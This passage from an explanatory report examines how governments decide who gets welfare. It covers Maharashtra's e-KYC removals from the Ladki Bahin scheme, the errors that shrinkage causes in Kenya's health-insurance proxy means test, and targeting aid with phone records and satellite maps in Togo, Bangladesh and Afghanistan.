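| Paid income tax | Not given | Not given | About 1.2 million |
| Owned a four-wheeled vehicle | Not given | About 500,000 | Not given |
| Government job in the family | 442,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Already in another scheme | 360,000 | Not given | Nearly 500,000 |
| Too many claimants in one household | Nearly 250,000 | Not given | Not given |
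| Over 65 | 180,000 | Not given | Over 450,000 |

The department's three figures add up to about 8 million, so it disputes only the remaining 1.2 million. Later that month Pudhari News, a Marathi-language outlet, reported a similar total of 8.07 million ineligible women, with 16.6 million eligible. Mid-Day's *Ladki Bahin Yojana* (2026) reports that an opposition leader, Vijay Wadettiwar, was still using the 9.21 million figure in August. In all these accounts, unfinished e-KYC is by far the biggest reason.

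Chief Minister Devendra Fadnavis has said that the state removed only ineligible women (The Hitavada, *80 lakh women become ineligible for Ladki Bahin scheme after e-KYC deadline*, 2026). The evidence doesn't support that, because a woman who did not finish an online form may be rich or poor. The department promised that no eligible woman would suffer injustice, but it made an exception for those who had not completed e-KYC, and most of the wrongly removed women are probably in that group.

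Figures in Outlook India allow a rough estimate of how many eligible women the state cut off for not completing the check. About 18.1 million women completed it, and the state removed about 3 million of them (17 percent) for breaking a rule. If the 6.2 million who did not complete it broke the rules at the same rate, about 5.2 million of them were eligible. The real number is probably lower, because some must have died or left the state, and women who knew they earned too much had little reason to finish the form. But even if half were ineligible, the state cut off 3.1 million eligible women. The number would be below a million only if more than about 84 percent of those who did not finish were ineligible, five times the rate among those who did.

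Some women who completed the form still lost their payments. One question, written in Marathi, was whether it was true that nobody in the family had a government job. About 2.4 million women gave the answer that meant somebody did, and the system automatically stopped their payments, according to Free Press Journal's *24 lakh women wrongly tagged as government employees*. The state has only 800,000 to 900,000 government employees. Lokmat Times' *'Ladki Bahin' beneficiaries get deadline until Mar 31 for correction in KYC* (2026) reports that payments also stopped for women whose Aadhaar and bank details did not match.

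Most of the women caught by the badly worded question seem to have recovered their payments. About 2 million women had corrected errors in their e-KYC by the end of April, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ladki Bahin Beneficiary Count Rises To 1.77 Crore After E-KYC Drive*, and only 442,000 remained disqualified over a government job in July. The drop from 2.4 million to 442,000 is also about 2 million, though the two groups may not be the same women. Some of the 442,000 may have missed the deadline to change their answer. In July the department said it was still re-verifying women who had completed e-KYC and lost their payments.

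### What the savings figures count

Maharashtra had good reason to check its list. About 14,000 men had enrolled in a scheme for women, and hundreds of thousands of recipients were receiving another benefit that made them ineligible. Sanjay Shirsat, a state minister, said car owners and income taxpayers had been collecting money meant for poor women. If the 3 million women removed for breaking a rule were ineligible, keeping them on the list would have cost the state 54 billion rupees a year.

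Governments tend to claim larger savings than this because the simplest calculation multiplies the number of people removed by the amount each would have received, which counts every removal as a prevented fraud. In Jharkhand, where about 88 percent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, this would overstate the savings from removing ghosts about eightfold. It would also count rations that nobody had been collecting as savings, and leave out the cost of the machines and the days people spend trying to get back on the list.

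Maharashtra's best-known figure has a similar problem. Ineligible recipients reportedly received around 140 billion rupees before the payments stopped, but that total almost certainly includes payments to women who had only failed to complete e-KYC. At 1,500 rupees a month, it equals about 93 million payments. That would be 31 payments for each of the 3 million women who broke a rule, too many for a scheme only about two years old. Spread across all 9.2 million, it would be about ten each, which is possible.

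The state saves 13.8 billion rupees a month by removing 9.2 million women. About 4.5 billion of that would have gone to women it found ineligible, and the other 9.3 billion to women who did not finish the form.

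## Predicting income where none is recorded

Maharashtra removed about 1.6 million women from its cash scheme because their families earned too much. A government can enforce an income limit only if it can find out what families earn, and in much of Africa tax and payroll files cover too few people to show this. In Kenya, only 17 percent of workers have a salaried job with a payslip, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan online magazine. The rest farm, sell vegetables, wash clothes or do other work that leaves no reliable record of income.

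Kenya nevertheless charges nearly every household for health insurance according to its income. The Social Health Authority (SHA), which replaced an older insurance fund in October 2024, sets the premium at 2.75 percent of income, with a minimum of KSh300 (about $2.30) a month. Employers deduct the premium from salaried workers' pay. For everyone else, the SHA estimates income from living conditions, using a proxy means test.

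### From a survey to a premium

Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, helped formalise the method in the mid-1990s. Statisticians start with a household survey that covers both consumption and living conditions. They usually prefer consumption to income because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict consumption from the other answers:

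log(consumption per person) = a + sum of (weight × trait)

The constant a is the same for every household. A trait is either a number, such as how many people live in the home, or a yes-or-no answer recorded as 1 or 0. Statisticians use the logarithm so that a few very rich families do not dominate the fit. The logarithm also lets each weight be read roughly as a percentage, so a weight of 0.08 for a radio raises the estimate by about 8 percent whether the household is poor or rich.

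Here is the sum for an imaginary family of four, with invented weights:

| Term | Adds |
|---|---|
| Constant | 8.40 |
| Four people in the home, at −0.10 each | −0.40 |
| Has electricity | 0.25 |
| Head finished secondary school | 0.20 |
| Owns a radio | 0.08 |
| Total | 8.53 |

The total is the natural logarithm of about 5,060, so the formula estimates that each person consumes about KSh5,060 a month. The family's estimated consumption is then KSh20,260, and its premium is 2.75 percent of that, or KSh557. If the family actually lives on KSh3,000 per person a month, it should pay KSh330.

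Kenya's formula uses 43 traits, with separate weights for towns and the countryside. The government published the equation in its official gazette in March 2024, but not the traits or their weights. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told reporters that the equation was unintelligible.

The formula predicts consumption, although the law charges a share of income. The two differ greatly for a widow who relies on money from her daughter to eat. South Africa's High Court ruled that such gifts do not count as income for the country's grant, but in Kenya the regression's weights were fitted to spending that includes them.

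### Why the poorest get estimates that are too high

R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in log consumption that the formula explains. Journalists who rebuilt Kenya's formula found an R² of 0.46 for rural households and 0.66 for urban ones, which is normal for formulas of this kind. R² also determines how much the formula overestimates the consumption of poor households.

Call a household's actual log consumption y and the prediction p. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, picks the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The rest follows in four steps:

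1. The errors, y − p, are uncorrelated with the predictions. If they were correlated, stretching or squeezing the predictions would give a better fit.
2. Since y is the prediction plus the error, the covariance of p and y equals the variance of p.
3. The slope of predicted on actual values is the covariance of p and y divided by the variance of y, so it equals Var(p)/Var(y).
4. Var(p)/Var(y) is R².

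A rural household one log unit below the mean consumes about 37 percent as much as a typical one. On average the formula places it only 0.46 below the mean, an effect statisticians call shrinkage towards the mean. This overestimates the household's consumption by 0.54 log units, or a factor of about 1.7, so a premium set in proportion to the estimate is about 1.7 times what it should be.

Households that give identical answers get identical consumption estimates, even if one has just lost its only earner. The estimate is about right for the average of these households, so it is too high for the poorest. Officials can truthfully call the formula unbiased, because households with the same estimate do consume about that much on average. The bias appears only when somebody sorts households by actual consumption.

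| R² | Charge one log unit below the mean, relative to the correct one | Charge one log unit above the mean, relative to the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everybody pays the same) | 2.7 times | 0.37 times |
| 0.46 (rural Kenya) | 1.7 times | 0.58 times |
| 0.66 (urban Kenya) | 1.4 times | 0.71 times |
| 0.90 (hypothetical) | 1.1 times | 0.90 times |

The factor of 1.7 is probably somewhat too high, because the survey makes some families look poorer than they are when they forget purchases or the interviewer comes in a bad month. If a fifth of the variation in measured consumption were such noise, the slope against true consumption would be 0.46/0.8, or 0.575, and the overcharge would be a factor of about 1.5.

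### Rebuilding Kenya's formula

Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) summarises its investigation with The Guardian and the Kenyan investigative outlet Africa Uncensored. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked the SHA for its formula, traits and weights. The SHA did not answer until the country's ombudsman ordered it to. In November the SHA released the formula and the 43 traits, but not the weights, and confirmed that it had fitted the weights to a 2021 government survey of 17,000 households.

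The reporters obtained the same survey and fitted their own weights. They fitted the regressions on 80 percent of the households and kept the other 20 percent for testing. Academics at three universities reviewed the work.

In the test, the formula overestimated consumption for 80 percent of the poorest households and estimated it correctly for 16 percent. It underestimated consumption for more than 60 percent of the wealthiest. The exclusion error, the share of households in a poor group that the formula placed above that group, was 39 percent for the poorest 40 percent and more than half for the poorest quarter. Choosing households at random would have missed 60 percent and 75 percent of these groups, respectively, so the formula does help identify who is poor.

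The formula does worst with poor families who do not look poor. Lighthouse Reports found that it was more likely to miss a poor household that had electricity, a head who had finished secondary school or a home in a better-off county. One survey entry describes an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a county who collect rainwater to drink and sometimes skip meals. The formula would charge them more than 2.5 times what they should pay, partly because they have a covered toilet and a radio and he once spent a year at a vocational school. It also estimated the income of a young farmhand in Meru, who walks four kilometres to work, at nearly twice what she earns, partly because she has wooden walls, electricity and a high-school education.

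The SHA's own program may clean the data or adjust the estimates in undisclosed ways that the reconstruction does not capture. Trained interviewers also collected the survey answers, while applicants fill in the SHA's form themselves and may hide a radio or misunderstand a question. The SHA says it tries to prevent this by filling in some answers from government databases, but that would bring back the risk of outdated and mismatched records. Shrinkage follows from the equation the SHA disclosed, however, so different weights or slightly cleaner data would change how much shrinkage occurs without eliminating it.

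An overestimate does not always lead to an overcharge, though, because there is a minimum premium of KSh300. That is 2.75 percent of about KSh10,900, so any household whose estimate is below that amount pays KSh300. A rural family of four living at half the 2021 poverty line of KSh3,947 per person a month consumes about KSh7,900. If the formula estimates 1.7 times that, or KSh13,400, the family pays KSh369 instead of KSh300, which is 23 percent too much, while the estimate is 70 percent too high. Even with a perfect estimate, the family would pay more than 2.75 percent of its consumption.

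### The consultants' warning and the two-step fix

The SHA had hired IDinsight, an international consultancy, to evaluate the formula. IDinsight finished its report in late September 2024, days before the launch, and *Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, 2026) later published parts of it. IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and Kenyans had been through several economic shocks since the interviews. IDinsight wrote that without new data, the formula was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people could pay.

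There was no new national survey, so IDinsight proposed changing the method. A first model would sort households into low-, middle- and high-income groups, and a second would place each household in a narrower band within its group. Both would use logistic regression, which predicts the probability that a household belongs to a category. Fixed rules would then override some results. For instance, any household whose head was retired, a housewife or out of work would go into the KSh5,000 to KSh10,000 band.

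IDinsight estimated that these changes would improve predictions for low-income households by 7 percent, but did not guarantee any overall improvement. In the reporters' replication, the two-step version put 47 percent of households in the correct band, compared with 54 percent for the original regression, and it overcharged a larger share of poor households.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. IDinsight had collected some data of its own in 2024, while the reporters tested its changes on the 2021 survey, and a correction that suits 2024 incomes could easily look worse against older ones. Still, the disagreement shows that nobody had solid evidence the fix worked when the government began using the means test on millions of people. It is also unclear whether the SHA ever adopted the fix. The agency's disclosure of November 2025 described the original regression, and neither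 the SHA nor Safaricom, the telecoms company that shared responsibility for implementation, answered the reporters' questions.

One source told the reporters that two other advisers, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, had also warned that the test would work poorly for people with irregular earnings. A roof is a poor guide to this month's wages because it doesn't change when its owner loses her job.

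### Choosing whom to overcharge

David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design for a US-funded consultancy, said the designers could either classify poor households correctly and undercharge some rich ones, or classify rich households correctly and overcharge more of the poor. He said the government chose the second option. A rich man who is undercharged "will never own up", as Mukami and colleagues quote him, whereas a poor family has a reason to appeal.

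Ordinary least squares overestimates the incomes of the poor and underestimates those of the rich in the same proportion, so it does not make the choice Khaoya described. In the reconstruction, most of the wealthiest households were still getting a discount. To make that choice, the SHA would have to raise everybody's estimate or use stricter cut-offs, and the reporters found neither in the disclosed formula. But one engineer recalled officials asking whether the model could have "a higher yield". Either the government made the choice outside the published equation, or it accepted the regression's errors and justified them later.

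His argument also depends heavily on appeals. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi and struggled to pay while pregnant, appealed through the automated line and was refused without being given a reason. Even an attentive official would struggle with such a case, because a woman with no payslip can't easily document how little she earns, which is why the government decided to estimate her income.

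### The Authority's defence

The SHA answered the investigation in May 2026. According to Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, the SHA said the old fund had charged some informal workers 5 percent of their income and some high earners as little as 0.17 percent. The fund charged informal workers a flat KSh500 a month, which is 5 percent of KSh10,000. A family with that income now pays KSh300 if the estimate of its income is roughly correct.

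Kenya's means test spreads the burden more fairly than a flat fee that raises a similar sum, and the SHA understated this advantage. A flat fee is equivalent to a formula with an R² of zero. If both systems charged the average rural household the same amount, the flat fee would overcharge a household one log unit below the mean by a factor of 2.7, while the means test would overcharge it by a factor of 1.7.

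But the SHA isn't charging the old amount. It reports these monthly premiums for informal households:

| Monthly premium | Share of informal households |
|---|---|
| KSh300–500 | 45% |
| KSh501–850 | 47% |
| KSh1,001–3,499 | 7.1% |
| Above KSh3,500 | 0.4% |

The agency emphasises that 92 percent pay KSh850 or less. By the same figures, about 54 percent pay more than the old KSh500 fee. That fee was voluntary for informal workers, while the new premium is compulsory. A low premium also does not prove that the estimate is accurate, since a family that owes KSh300 but is billed KSh800 is counted in the 92 percent. Shrinkage pushes households into the middle bands, so the formula would produce a bunched distribution like this one even if true incomes were much more unequal.

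Some families can't pay even if the formula correctly identifies them as poor. Peris Nduta, who washes clothes in Nairobi and has four children, broke her leg and learned at the hospital that her premium was KSh650 a month, which implies a monthly household income of about KSh23,600. If five people live in her home, that is KSh4,700 each, well below the urban poverty line of KSh7,193. The estimate may still have been too high for a washerwoman, but it did not class her as well-off. Her immediate problem was having to pay a whole year's premium, KSh7,800, before an operation. Her friends raised less than half of it, and she went home and waited another week for surgery.

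The Elephant says KSh650 can be 10 percent or more of a poor person's income. This fits someone living alone, but for a family of four exactly at the urban poverty line, KSh650 is about 2.3 percent of income, which is less than the official rate. Whether a premium is an overcharge therefore depends heavily on household size.

The SHA now offers an instalment plan. It also says the government pays the full premium for indigent households, which it identifies from the social protection ministry's data. This protects a destitute family if it is already on the ministry's list.

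### What has changed since May 2026

The method has changed little. Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), a fact-checking guide from late November, says the SHA still uses the questionnaire to set premiums. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that President William Ruto announced in July that he planned to abandon means testing for university funding, and that Senator Boni Khalwale asked him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance and restore the old fund. In its explainer of 30 November, carried in allAfrica's *How SHA Works* (2026), the health ministry again promises that the state will pay for vulnerable households and that richer members will subsidise poorer ones.

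Registration has grown much faster than payment. Ruto told parliament in November that 33.7 million people had registered. According to the SHA's report to the end of March, cited by Africa Check, there were 12.6 million principal members in the informal sector and 4.2 million in the formal sector, but only 4.78 million active contributors in total. Employers deduct premiums automatically, so most active contributors are presumably salaried. If all 4.2 million formal members were paying, only about 580,000 informal members were paying, or fewer than one in twenty.

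Overcharging must account for some of this. But many people with a correct premium may prefer not to pay until they fall ill, especially if they have to pay for a year at once. The SHA could separate these causes by publishing the share of households that pay in each premium band.

### Evidence from other African countries

Kenya's results are fairly typical. In *Reaching Poor People*, Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) summarised their tests of the method on household surveys from several African countries. The method overestimated the consumption of the poorest fifth of households by 50 to 100 percent. The factor of 1.7 derived from Kenya's rural R², a 70 percent overestimate, is near the middle of that range. On average, the method classified 80 percent of poor households as not poor. The share was 55 percent in Nigeria and 95 percent in Ethiopia.

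The article also reports that the tests counted 40 percent of non-poor households as poor. This figure is almost certainly the share of households classified as poor that were not, which is the other common definition of inclusion error. Read literally, it would mean that the tests were twice as likely to classify a non-poor household as poor as they were a poor one, which contradicts the strong positive relationship that Brown and colleagues found between scores and consumption. If the first reading is right and 20 households in 100 are poor, the test selects only about seven, of which four are poor. It selects so few because shrinkage lifts most of the estimates above the poverty line.

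An agency can avoid part of that loss by ranking households and taking the lowest-scoring 20 percent instead of using a fixed line. This is one reason Kenya's 39 percent and the African average of 80 percent are not directly comparable. Kenya's figure is also for the poorest 40 percent, a larger group that is easier to identify.

Fitting the formula differently also helps. *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) used data from nine countries and found that methods focused on the poor, such as quantile regression, generally did better. Quantile regression can fit the lower part of the consumption distribution instead of the average, which lowers the estimates for families who might be poor. More poor families then qualify, but so do more families who are not poor.

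### Whether the alternatives are better

Defenders of proxy means tests accept that the tests make many errors but argue that other ways of finding the poor make more. Kenya's experience gives this argument some support. In 2020 it began paying health premiums for poor households. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024) reports that some counties selected households with a means test, while others relied on village elders and health volunteers who knew the families. Politicians and local chiefs influenced the selection, sometimes to reward supporters. The programme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48 percent completed biometric registration, and many never learned that they had cover.

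The political favouritism is a reason to use a formula based on the same questions for everyone. The other failures don't support using one, because more accurate selection doesn't help a household that nobody has told about its insurance. The brief doesn't report error rates for the two kinds of county, so it doesn't show which method found more of the poor. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the Kenyan investigation didn't make a comparison with other methods either.

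Brown and colleagues compared means testing with simpler ways of distributing cash payments from a fixed budget. A common form of the means test reduced poverty only slightly more than giving everybody the same small amount. Payments to simple categories, such as households with young children, reduced poverty about as much as the test, and on average reduced it more once the researchers allowed for delays and changes in families' circumstances.

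This weakens the case for means-testing cash more than it weakens Kenya's case for means-testing premiums, because universal cash reaches all the poor, while a flat premium takes the largest share of income from the poorest. The health insurance equivalent of universal cash is to charge no premiums and pay for care from taxes. That would eliminate wrong estimates, but the government would have to find the money, and its tax records miss the same informal workers. A cheaper compromise would be to charge KSh300 to every informal household except those whose estimated income is clearly high. This would still undercharge some prosperous traders, as the formula already does.

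### What a new survey would fix

The SHA says it will keep refining the test as registration brings in more household data (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). Registration data cover what toilets and radios millions of families have, but not what those families consume, so Kenya needs another detailed survey to provide the ground truth for new weights.

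A new survey would correct errors caused by an outdated formula. Suppose that living standards fall by 10 percent while people keep their old roofs and radios. A formula fitted before the fall would overestimate everybody's living standards by about 11 percent. Traits can also become worse predictors of income, as phone ownership does when phones become cheap enough for poor families. If wages and prices both rise and the agency does not adjust its old figures for inflation, the formula will instead underestimate what people earn in today's shillings. Interviewing more households in the poorest areas would also make the formula's weights more reliable there.

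None of this removes shrinkage. A brand-new survey with an R² of 0.46 would still lead to a 1.7-fold overcharge for the rural household one log unit below the mean. To cut the overcharge to 10 percent, the traits would have to explain about 90 percent of the variation in consumption. Better questions might help somewhat, and researchers have tried adding phone records, but 90 percent is far above even Kenya's urban figure. A neural network that predicts the average consumption of families with the same traits also has a slope equal to its R², so it helps only to the extent that it predicts better.

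The SHA could spread the estimates out by dividing each one's distance from the mean by 0.46. Poor households would then get the right estimate on average (on the log scale). But this would also make individual errors larger, raising their variance from 54 percent of the variance in consumption to 117 percent. Many poor families would pay the minimum, while other poor families with a radio and a school certificate would get even larger bills than they do now.

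### India's Family Score

In September 2026 the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur announced the Family Score, a system that estimates need without a questionnaire. Rediff's *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery* (2026) reports that the system uses data that government offices already hold and combines the predictions of several AI models. The institute developed it with the state of Andhra Pradesh. In the first phase, the partners examined whether such a system could replace household surveys.

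The institute says its models can outperform conventional surveys at judging a family's social and economic condition, for little extra cost. This claim by the developer is the main evidence that the system is accurate, and its strength depends on what the institute used as ground truth. To show that a model trained on survey answers is more accurate than those answers, somebody has to measure the same families more carefully, for example by recording their spending over several weeks. The models could well outperform the short questionnaires that officials use to award benefits, since families have a reason to understate what they own, and an electricity bill is harder to hide.

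The system avoids the cost of surveying millions of people about details such as their toilets, and its data may be newer than an old survey's. But it has to link records from different offices, with the same risk of false matches as in Telangana. Its estimates will shrink towards the mean unless the records predict consumption far better than Kenya's 43 traits do. It may also have the least data on the families who most need help. A household with no land deed, vehicle or electricity bill on file may be destitute, or the software may have failed to find its records.

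## Phone records and satellite images in place of a register

The Family Score depends on government files, and some governments hold very few. Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, had no social registry in 2020. Its last census, in 2011, had not asked about wealth or income. To find the poorest people during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used phone companies' records and a poverty map that researchers had made from satellite images.

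The phone method has five steps:

1. Interviewers ask a sample of phone users about their possessions or spending. The answers serve as ground truth.
2. Phone companies supply the same people's call records. A program turns these into hundreds of features, such as how often someone calls at night, how many people they call and how many cell towers their phone connects to.
3. A model learns which features go with poverty.
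4. The model scores every subscriber, including the millions whom nobody interviewed.
5. The agency pays applicants who score below a cut-off.

Targeting aid with phone records is a proxy means test that uses calling habits instead of housing and possessions. The same steps can be used with satellite images to score squares of land, which ranks places but not the people living in them. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022) explains that both methods aim to estimate wealth where no survey exists.

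### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo's government launched Novissi, which means "solidarity" in Ewé, in April 2020. The fullest account is *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), by Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, who helped to design the programme's rural phase and then evaluated it.

Togo used a voter roll in place of a registry. The electoral commission had updated the roll in late 2019, and it listed the home area and occupation of 3.6 million people. The commission calculated that this was 87 percent of adults, but the exact number of adults in Togo is unknown, and the share ranges from 83 to 98 percent under other population estimates.

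People enrolled by dialling a code on any basic phone and entering their voter details. The government paid them through mobile money, so anyone without access to a phone and a SIM card could not take part. The first phase covered people in and around Lomé, the capital, whose voter registration listed an informal occupation, such as hairdresser or taxi driver. About 510,000 of them received payments for three months, at $22.50 a month for women and $20 for men.

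The second phase began that November with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. The government used the satellite map to choose the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. In those cantons, it paid registrants whose phone records suggested they lived on less than $1.25 a day.

To train the phone model, interviewers called subscribers in those cantons in September 2020 and completed 8,915 surveys. The researchers matched the answers to about a thousand features of each person's phone use since March. Measuring consumption takes hours of questioning, too long for a phone call, so the researchers estimated it from 12 household traits, using a proxy means test that explained 48 percent of the variation in consumption nationally. The phone model was therefore trained to predict this estimate rather than measured consumption. A separate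 test fitted to rural households explained only 17 percent of the variation in their consumption, so the evaluation probably counts some people among the poorest who were not.

### How accurate the scores were

Novissi had enough money for 29 percent of rural registrants, so the researchers measured how many of the poorest 29 percent each method would have missed. They also simulated a national programme using a 2018–2019 survey that did measure consumption. The table gives the exclusion error of each method:

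| Way of choosing recipients | Rural Novissi | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers first | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupation (farming) | 59% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
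| Ten-question poverty scorecard | Not tested | 40% |
| Proxy means test | Not tested | 37% |

The last three methods need a registry of every household, which Togo did not have.

Aiken and colleagues report that, compared with geographic targeting, the phone model cut exclusion errors from 67 to 53 percent in the rural programme and from 52 to 50 percent in the national simulation. These are relative reductions of 21 and 4 percent. Compared with a hypothetical full registry, the phone model raised exclusion errors by 9 to 35 percent.

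The comparison with a registry is unfair to both methods. The researchers fitted the proxy means test to the same survey on which they tested it, while a real agency would probably use an old formula. But the simulation covers only the 4,171 of 6,171 surveyed households whose phone number matched the companies' records. Enumerators building a registry would also have visited the others, who tend to be poorer. Households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

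### Where poor people dropped out

An applicant could fail long before the model scored her. The paper's figures make it possible to follow 1,000 poor adults in the 100 cantons, on the assumption that they passed each early step at the same rate as everyone else:

| Step | Share who pass | People lost | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a voter card | 87% | 130 | 870 |
| Tries to register | 40% | 522 | 348 |
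| Completes registration | 72% | 97 | 251 |
| Has used the SIM card recently enough to get a score | 73–97% | 8–68 | 183–243 |
| Gets a score below the cut-off | 61% | 71–95 | 112–148 |

Only about 110 to 150 of the 1,000 would have received money, and by far the largest loss came before anyone applied. The 61 percent in the last row is the model's success rate among poor people who had registered. It is higher than the 47 percent for all poor people in the phone survey, possibly because those who registered were easier to identify.

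The table has no row for phones because the 40 percent already counts people without one as not having tried. In the 2018–2019 survey, half of rural adults owned a phone, and 77 percent of rural households had at least one. If only owners could apply, lack of a phone accounts for 50 of every 60 people who did not try. If people could also borrow a phone from someone in their household, it accounts for 23, and the other 37 either had not heard of the programme or had decided against it. Togolese people often share phones, so the true number is probably between 23 and 50.

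The loss at this step must have fallen more heavily on women, since 33 percent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of rural men. The researchers found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but they tested this only on heads of household with a matched phone number, so the test did not cover women without phones.

Registering took four attempts on average, and more than a quarter of those who tried never succeeded. Some who succeeded had bought a new SIM card or used a spare one, which left the model with no history to score. Improving the model would not have helped any of these people.

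### Tests in Bangladesh and Afghanistan

The same research community has since compared phone data with the two usual ways of finding the poor, surveys and community ranking. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test, for which the researchers worked with GiveDirectly in Cox's Bazar, southern Bangladesh. The programme gave about $300 each to 22,000 households and aimed to reach the poorest 21 percent. The researchers measured the consumption of 5,006 households, obtained phone records from all four operators, and had groups of 12 to 25 residents rank the households in their neighbourhoods.

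| Method | Exclusion error | Cost of screening one more household | Share of the greatest possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 48% | $1.25 | 58.5% |
| Phone model | 68% | About zero | 45.1% |
| Community ranking | 74% | $2.33 | 38.8% |
| Lottery | 79% | Not given | 32.6% |

The last column compares each method with perfect targeting at no cost. The comparison assumes that the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of a person's consumption, so a dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much.

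Here the phone model performed much closer to a lottery than to the proxy means test. It was cheaper, but the saving would have raised each payment only from $229 to $236. Community ranking was even worse at finding households with low consumption, but the researchers had asked residents who had the lowest socioeconomic status, which is not quite the same thing. Residents were more likely than the other two methods to choose widows and widowers, so some of their 74 percent error reflects a disagreement about who counts as poor.

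Phone data does better when a small budget has to cover many people. In Togo, where a survey would have cost about $4 per household, Aiken and colleagues calculated that the phone model produced 68.1 percent of the maximum benefit, slightly more than the 65.7 percent from a proxy means test. That calculation again leaves out households without a matched phone. They also applied the costs and accuracy from Togo and Bangladesh to 95 national aid budgets. The proxy means test was the better choice in 66 countries and the phone model in 10. In the other 19, the better choice depended on whether phone data worked as well as in Togo or as badly as in Bangladesh.

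In *Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2023) tested whether phone data could identify Afghan households that the government had classed as "ultra-poor" through a community ranking and a follow-up visit. Among 535 households with matched phones, phone data identified them almost as accurately as survey measures of assets or consumption. But those measures were poor guides to the government's list, since fewer than half of the ultra-poor households were among the poorest by either measure.

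The Afghan study also shows that accuracy depends heavily on how a programme treats households without phones. Only 72 percent of ultra-poor households owned a phone, compared with 88 percent of the others. The method's accuracy was "quite poor" if the programme treated households without phones as ineligible, but the method remained accurate if the programme treated them all as ultra-poor. The second rule makes sense where mainly the poor lack phones, but an agency would need another way to enrol and pay these households and would have to check that applicants were not hiding a phone. The rule would have achieved little in Cox's Bazar, because only 4 percent of households had no phone and they were no poorer than the rest.

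### What phone records can't detect

*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, from the same analysis run in four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual household assets was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in five Malawian cities and 0.20 in one rural Afghan province. The model therefore explains about 35 percent of the variation in household assets in Togo and 4 percent in the Afghan province.

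Part of the difference is due to who was in each sample. A national sample includes both city traders and remote farmers, who are easy to tell apart. When the researchers restricted the Togolese and Ivorian samples to rural people, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.37. Aid programmes often work only in poor rural areas, where the model is least accurate.

The predictions were also much better for lasting poverty than for sudden hardship. Correlations were at most 0.17 for food security and 0.03 for income. This is a serious limitation for emergency aid, because Novissi's model could identify people who had been poor for years, but there is little reason to think it could have identified a driver who had lost his income the week before. Aiken and colleagues suggest training a model on falls in consumption after a crisis, but that would require surveys before and after the crisis.

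### How quickly the predictions go out of date

Poverty estimates based on phone records go out of date as people's incomes, phones and calling habits change. In Togo, a model and phone records that were about 18 months old identified 10 to 14 percent fewer of the poorest people than a current model and records did. That loss is nearly as large as the phone model's advantage over geographic targeting. Of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey, 21 percent had not been on the network in 2019, so 2019 records would have produced no score for them.

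Proxy means tests also go out of date. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock found in *Moving targets* that the tests' accuracy falls by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points a year in six countries. They divide the loss into model decay, in which a trait such as owning a radio no longer predicts the same income, and data decay, in which a family's recorded traits are no longer true. Programmes typically update the formula every five to eight years, by which time accuracy would have fallen by 7.5 to 15 points. The Bangladesh study cites the same research for a fall of 9 points a year, presumably on a different measure of accuracy.

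An agency can fix data decay in a phone system cheaply by asking the companies for new records. Model decay requires new interviews.

### Poverty maps from satellite images

To make a satellite poverty map, researchers take average household wealth from a survey for several thousand villages and neighbourhoods. A program converts satellite images of those places into numerical features that reflect, for example, buildings, roads and fields. A model learns which features correlate with wealth and estimates the wealth of every other place from its image.

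Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested such maps in ten countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria. The maps ranked places fairly well across whole countries, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.83 between the predicted and actual order. The correlations were 0.51 to 0.74 within cities and 0.40 to 0.82 within the countryside, and every country had a clear drop from its national figure in at least one of the two. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns from countryside, which is easy in satellite images and helps predict wealth because towns are usually richer.

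The researchers then simulated aid programmes that used the maps to choose the poorest fifth of places. In eight countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, rural areas tended to receive too little, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Shrinkage, which also affects Kenya's health premiums, is the likely cause because it makes poor villages look richer than they are. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas tended to receive too much. Wealth in those two countries depends less on living in a town, and the maps missed poor city districts because those districts were built up.

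Setting separate cut-offs for urban and rural places removed most of this bias, but only when reliable official labels showed which places were urban. The correction did not work with labels predicted from the images. A government with poor records may therefore lack the information it needs to correct the map.

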